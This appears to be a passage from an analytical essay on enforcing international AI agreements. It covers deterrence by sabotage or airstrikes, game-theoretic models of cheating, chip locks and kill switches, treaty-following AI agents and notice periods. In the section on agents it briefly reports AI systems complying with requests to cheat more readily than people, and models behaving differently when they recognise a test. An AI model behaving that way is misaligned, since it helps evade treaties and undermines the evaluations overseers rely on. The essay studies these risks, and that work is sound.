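A government that wanted MAIM to work would have to do nearly the opposite. Delaney's examples include building data centres in remote places, where attacks would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals could see what was happening inside. A government would probably struggle to justify this to the companies that own the data centres. Weak security would also let in criminals and countries outside the treaty.

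Delaney gives one of the few numerical estimates, for a case in which the United States leads and China feels threatened. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China expects near-total loss of power. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or strikes, and then a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The first two figures imply a 42% chance of serious Chinese action, well below the 81% needed for deterrence in the earlier model with a prize of 100. All these numbers are rough, but they give no reason to think that an American president would feel sure of being stopped.

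### Air strikes on a nuclear power

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *Time*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) made the best-known case for going further. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster of chips, he wanted the members to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear war, and that allied nuclear powers would accept some risk of such a war.

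He shares MIRI's view that superintelligence would kill everyone, whereas some people would survive even a nuclear war. He later explained that he meant conventional strikes and had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. He thought members should go ahead even if the country had nuclear weapons, and should say so beforehand. The worst outcome would be for a country like Russia to build the data centre because it thought the allies were bluffing when they weren't.

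Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical disaster more than the war his proposal might cause. The objection is strongest when the target is a major power, because a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe would then depend on a threat that could cause one. An attack might also start a war without stopping the AI project.

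Stopping a training run could take more than one raid. Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A treaty that concentrated chips in a few declared sites would reduce the number of targets, and destroying one very large data centre might be enough to interrupt a run. But the owner could resume it elsewhere if it had a saved copy of the model and enough spare chips. The attacked country's military would also have only minutes to decide whether a long-range missile on its radar carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

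Hendrycks and colleagues cite past discussion of preventive strikes on the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes as evidence that major powers consider such strikes. The United States considered attacking China's programme before its first nuclear test in 1964, and in 1969 a Soviet official asked how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on it. Neither country attacked. Before the 1964 test, China had no bomb to retaliate with, so it was a much easier target than the United States or China would be now. Iran, whose nuclear programme other countries have bombed, has no nuclear weapons either.

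### Who would believe the threat

Belief in extinction can make a strike rational, but only under fairly demanding conditions. Let x be the chance that a violator's project will kill everyone if nobody stops it, and s the chance that a strike prevents this. Let w be the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and h the harm of that war as a fraction of the harm of extinction. Leaving out smaller costs, leaders who compare the two risks should strike if

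sx > wh.

Whether a strike would work matters as much as how dangerous leaders think the AI project is. If s and h are both 0.5, the condition becomes x > w, so leaders who saw a 30% chance of nuclear war would attack only if they put the risk from the project above 30%. If the chance of war were still 30% but the strike had only a 10% chance of stopping the project, x would have to be greater than 1.5, which is impossible for a probability, so even leaders who were certain that superintelligence would be fatal should not order the strike.

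A small country without nuclear weapons, by contrast, might have one large data centre and no way to start a nuclear war, which would make s about 0.9 and w perhaps 0.01. With h still at 0.5, an attack would make sense to leaders who saw even a 1% chance that the project would kill everyone. The small country should therefore believe the threat even if the leaders making it are mostly sceptical about the danger.

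A major power would believe a threat of air strikes only if it thought the coalition's leaders were very frightened of superintelligence and fairly sure the strikes would succeed. It could judge their fear by how they treated their own AI industry. Leaders who had closed profitable data centres and cut off research their generals wanted would be more convincing than leaders who had only made speeches. If they responded to a breach by restarting their own training runs, they would show that they feared losing the race more than they feared superintelligence. A coalition that threatens both air strikes and a return to racing may therefore make its threat of strikes less credible.

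An extreme demand might also lead the target to speed up its AI research. If China told the United States to close its AI laboratories within six months or face missile strikes, American leaders would probably suspect a bluff, and they would worry that giving in would invite more ultimatums. They could use the six months to hide data centres and speed up research, partly in the hope that better AI would defend them. The demand would be more legitimate if the target had already agreed to a treaty, but leaders who had just broken that treaty might not care.

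Fear of domination could make a threat more believable than fear of extinction would, because leaders can fear domination without believing that AI could kill everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would not feel safe just because the United States promised to use superintelligence peacefully. Neither would China, and both have enough nuclear weapons to make an American president hesitate. But according to Mazarr, Chinese experts generally see AI as a gradual competition in which widespread use matters as much as having the best model. If he's right, an American government that broke a treaty today would have little reason to expect a Chinese missile attack.

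## Agreements designed to need little punishment

A government that doubts anyone would attack it might still keep a treaty if it had little to gain from cheating or couldn't easily cheat. Several proposals for creating these conditions rely on a shared fear of superintelligence, chips that block forbidden computations, AI agents that refuse illegal orders, advance warning of large training runs, or a legal way to withdraw from the treaty.

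### Fear of superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against an American race to superintelligence from its supporters' own assumptions. Supporters assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. If so, a rival that saw an American project nearing completion would have good reason to attack it or steal the results. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower the rest of their own country.

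Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. It does better by holding back too if 10p > 2p + (1 − p), so p only has to exceed one in nine. Inspectors wouldn't have to be very good, and Katzke and Futerman think punishment would rarely be necessary.

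This result depends on the score of 2 for racing alone. A government that expected to control the system and wanted to dominate its rivals might score racing alone at 12 instead. It would then do better by racing whatever its rival did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the government would race even if it trusted its rival not to.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how even a government that fears superintelligence might build it. American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They consider the two outcomes equally bad, so they build it. Good monitoring could change their minds by bringing the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. But if they put their own risk of losing control at only 2%, monitoring would have to bring the chance of a Chinese project below 2% as well. The more confident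 a government is that it can control superintelligence, the better the monitoring it will need before it holds back.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from MIRI researchers' site If Anyone Builds It, argues that no government would cheat if it understood the threat, because building superintelligence would be suicide. It concedes that a leader might be reckless enough to try if the odds looked like a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but it considers the real odds far worse.

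Many AI researchers would give odds closer to the reckless leader's. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. That figure includes the possibility that countries cooperate, so the risk from an uncontrolled race would presumably be higher.

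Aarne and Petrie also offer a simple model of how much these estimates matter. It scores mutual restraint as 1, and either losing the race or a catastrophe as 0. Let V be the value a government puts on winning, c the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and f the chance that the first country to break the agreement wins the race. Breaking it pays if

V(1 − c)f > 1.

The table shows how high f can go before the government would rather cheat.

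| Chance of catastrophe (c) | V = 1.5 | V = 2 | V = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 40% | Never cheats | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 90% | Never cheats | Never cheats | Never cheats |

Aarne and Petrie consider a V of up to 1.5 and a c of at least 10% reasonable, which makes an agreement look fairly stable. But a government with a V of 5 would prefer a race with even odds to the treaty unless it thought catastrophe very likely. According to Lawfare, participants in the current race believe the winner will "rule the world", which suggests some of them put V quite high.

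A government with those beliefs would probably never sign. A greater danger is that a frightened government signs and a more confident one replaces it. MIRI's draft treaty might have to last for decades, through many changes of leadership in Washington and at least a few in Beijing. A leader who expected to control the system personally might even welcome the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman consider a danger.

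The MIRI researchers rely on pressure as well as fear. They expect even a sceptical leader to back down when facing a coalition of the United States, China, Russia and other powers that all believe their survival is at stake. That would probably work against most countries, but if the sceptic were the American president, the coalition would have lost its strongest member. Katzke and Futerman also think the prospect of war may be "enforcement enough", so their argument still depends partly on a threat that a major power might not believe.

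### Chips that block forbidden work

An agreement could change what governments' chips can do instead of changing what governments want. Aarne and Petrie describe two ways to use the tamper-resistant processors mentioned earlier, which would sit beside each AI chip.

In a verification agreement, the processor only reports what the AI chip has done, and other governments must decide how to respond to a violation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes the same point about tools such as location checks, which can detect violations but can't enforce compliance on their own. In a rule-based agreement, the processor blocks forbidden work, which might include training a model above a certain size that hasn't passed safety tests.

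No government could change the rules alone, because the processor would accept new rules only if every major party had digitally signed them. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, so that nobody could keep using an old version, and a chip without current rules would lock itself. That would let any one party shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign new rules. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the existing rules, although with three parties, two could still outvote the third.

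Several governments could also hold the keys jointly. Chips would need an operating licence signed by each government, so any of them could switch off much of the others' computing. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a less explosive version of MAIM. The aim would be to give some bargaining power to the country that was behind, and they don't expect governments to use the switch regularly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which include some kind of kill switch.

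Rivals would have to trust the hardware, and each would suspect the other of hiding a back door in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each side, that must agree before the chip will run. Testers could also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 doctored chips, and would almost certainly pick at least one of 10,000. This should catch tampering on the scale of a large training run, but a spy might need only one doctored chip to steal a finished model.

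### When a government seizes the chips

If the American government broke the agreement and sent soldiers into every data centre on its territory, chips that only verify compliance would still work perfectly. Other governments would stop receiving reports, which would warn them that something was wrong, but the processors would not slow the training run.

If the chips enforce the rules, the soldiers who capture them still can't use them for the forbidden run. Engineers might have to open the enclosures one by one without destroying the chips inside, which would be slow with 100,000 of them. The government could also start making chips without locks. Aarne and Petrie think this would be gradual enough for other countries to react, especially if they had spread the supply chain so that no bloc could make chips alone. But that arrangement would have to survive a member changing its mind, and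 Scher and Thiergart think even shared export controls would be hard to make that robust. A flaw in the locks' software could also let the government unlock every chip at once.

Joint licences could help if the locks failed only in part. Suppose engineers removed the limit on training but the chips still needed a new licence every 30 days, and the other governments stopped signing as soon as the soldiers arrived. At the speeds assumed earlier, 100,000 chips would complete about a fifth of their 145-day run before they locked. A million chips would finish it in two weeks, while the old licence was still valid. Weekly licences would stop the faster run about halfway. But any serious quarrel between governments could then, within a week, shut down the AI systems that hospitals and banks use.

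Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator could cut the power to all the chips in a monitored data centre from a single point. They consider only technical feasibility, not sovereignty. If a government broke the agreement and seized the data centre, the operator would be working for that government and might not cut the power.

Locks also have no effect on chips that lack them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect an AI agreement to fail first at finding hidden chips. They cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that about 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist. Epoch AI has identified the data centres that hold 15% of them, although it looked only for large sites. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. A government that hid 0.5% of the total would have about 100,000 chips. Replacing existing chips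 with locked ones would take years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) leaves hardware locks to the third phase of its plan because engineers still need time to develop them.

Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would often be more stable than one that locks both sides' chips. If a government secretly learned to unlock its own chips, its rival's would still be locked, and the cheater could build a long lead while the rival worked out how to unlock them. Under a verification agreement, the rival could resume training as soon as it noticed the cheating. In their model, with V at 1.5 and c at 10%, a government complies if cheating first gives it a 55% chance of winning the race but cheats if the chance is 90%.

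They make an exception for the case where breaking the rules for a few hours could give a country a decisive advantage, but they don't think that is plausible at present. They also admit that a verification agreement could collapse very suddenly, because everyone would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready to use. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone might reasonably prefer locks anyway, because the verification agreement depends on each side's threat to resume racing.

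### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

Governments will probably use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for more and more of their work. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes agents that obey their government unless an order would breach a particular treaty.

They worry that agents without this restriction would make cheating easier. A secret project today needs human staff, some of whom may object, talk to journalists, or fear foreign sanctions. AI agents would be less likely to do any of this. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. If agents replaced most of the staff on a secret AI project, inspectors would also have fewer potential whistleblowers.

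One way to build a treaty-following agent is to make it write out its legal reasoning before it acts. It would look for parts of its task that might breach the treaty, find the relevant articles, and consider the plausible readings of each. If the text was unclear, it might consult rulings by a tribunal set up under the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the action was to breach the treaty and refuse if the risk was too high. For example, an agent told to split a large training run among 20 data centres should add up the computation and refuse if the total exceeded the treaty's limit.

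This proposal assumes that the agent understands the treaty and that its written reasoning guides what it does. The evidence is mixed. AI-written arguments submitted anonymously to an international law competition in 2025 got average to superior marks, although the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, AI models correctly described how lawyers identify customary international law, but had done a general literature search instead. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in the proposal's assumption that an AI system can "reflect" on legal issues and then decide to refuse.

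Checking the agents would be harder still. A government could publish the treaty text and the standing instructions it gives its agents, but other countries would need evidence that the agents in use have them. Baker and colleagues describe ways to identify the models, code and data behind large-scale AI use so that inspectors can test them. They don't claim that these methods would catch violations that need little computing, so the methods would suit a model serving millions of people better than a few hundred agents in an intelligence service. AI models also sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, so passing one might not prove much.

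Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that a government could evade the treaty by giving the forbidden work to agents in another department. To rule this out, its rival would have to inspect agents in the military and the intelligence services, which few governments would allow. A government could also retrain the agents to remove the restriction, or have its own engineers start the run by hand.

Treaty-following agents therefore probably offer little protection against a major power that has decided to cheat. They could be more useful to a leader whose officials might cheat without permission, as Yeltsin's seem to have done with biological weapons. They would also help an honest government that couldn't otherwise prove its good faith. If an ordinary agent broke a treaty in its government's interest, other countries would have trouble telling whether anyone had ordered it to, and might assume that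 the government had.

### Warning without a limit

Another approach is to demand less of the parties. Mark Daley, writing for War on the Rocks, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare every training run above a certain size before it started and let the other side monitor it. They could still train models as large as they liked.

National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask for limited access to a site if they didn't match. The two governments would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what would happen after one.

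This is an easier bargain because neither country gives up a model it wants to build. A cheater also gains less, since it could have trained the same model openly and gets only surprise from doing it secretly. In the deterrence model described earlier, when inspectors were good and the gain from cheating was small, about a one-in-four chance of a response was enough to deter a violation. The threat of a response would also be more believable, because a government that discovered an undeclared run could protect itself by speeding up its own work. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants wanted countries to do much the same if someone seized an atomic plant.

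Daley thinks both governments would want such an agreement only if they expected AI development to continue, doubted that a small lead could become a lasting monopoly, and thought the burden of catching up in an emergency outweighed the benefits of secrecy. If a lead might be permanent, the country ahead would have no reason to take part.

The United States could be in that position. If it is about seven months ahead, as Finke assumes, Chinese declarations would mostly cover models similar to ones the United States had already built. China would learn from American declarations when to start an emergency programme, or when to attempt theft or sabotage. If a run took 145 days, China would have almost five months to act. American leaders who hoped to win the race outright would give up surprise and get very little in return.

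Besides the size of each run, a series of monitoring reports could also reveal how often a company experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The other side could store these reports and analyse them years later with better AI. Daley wants a system in which each country can check exactly what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, but he says nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. The two sides would also have to agree on how much uncertainty to accept. During the test ban talks of 1963, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley regards both numbers as political judgements rather than technical estimates.

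A warning helps only if a government can act on it. A government that can't catch up before the training run ends has to choose between accepting the result and attacking the project. And if superintelligence would kill everyone, a declared training run is as dangerous as a secret one.

### Notice periods and fixed terms

A government may also be less tempted to cheat if it can see a lawful route to more powerful AI. Finke proposes a five-year agreement on training limits. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limits safely, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Until then, any member could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

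An agreement would have to set conditions for relaxing its limits that developers couldn't satisfy on paper while the danger remained. Finke describes a safety test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An agreement that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon. Finke also considers relaxing the limits if no serious AI incidents occur, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could then cause an incident deliberately.

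With a fixed term, everyone knows when the limits might end. Finke warns that developers who expected no renewal could spend the last part of the term preparing to expand. A government that wanted to leave could do the same and then refuse to extend the agreement, without violating it or giving notice. It would still have kept to the limits for five years, which might be very valuable if other countries used the time to make AI safer.

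To work out the notice period, Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre for them. Construction might take only four months. A member that gave four months' notice when construction began could legally exceed the limit by the time the outsider was ready to train. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. Finke wouldn't include a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

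Four months is therefore roughly the longest that a member could safely wait before responding to an outsider. Finke doesn't calculate how much time the other members would need if a member left to build superintelligence. They would want as much as possible, and MIRI's draft sets a notice period of 12 months. A longer notice period gives better protection against a member that leaves, but makes it harder to respond to outsiders.

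Suppose the United States gave four months' notice under Finke's rules and China gave its own notice the next day. China could start training a day after the United States, so leaving first would give the United States almost no head start. But the United States would keep any lead it already had, and it could build data centres and improve its algorithms during the four months. The two governments could also use that time to negotiate, particularly if the United States' complaint was about an outsider or an unfair rule.

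A notice requirement can't stop a government that refuses to wait, and concern for its reputation may not be enough if it has a lot to gain by starting early. Japan lost relatively little by waiting, because battleships took years to build anyway. A government that already had a million AI chips could finish a frontier training run in two weeks, so a four-month notice period would be about eight times as long as the run.
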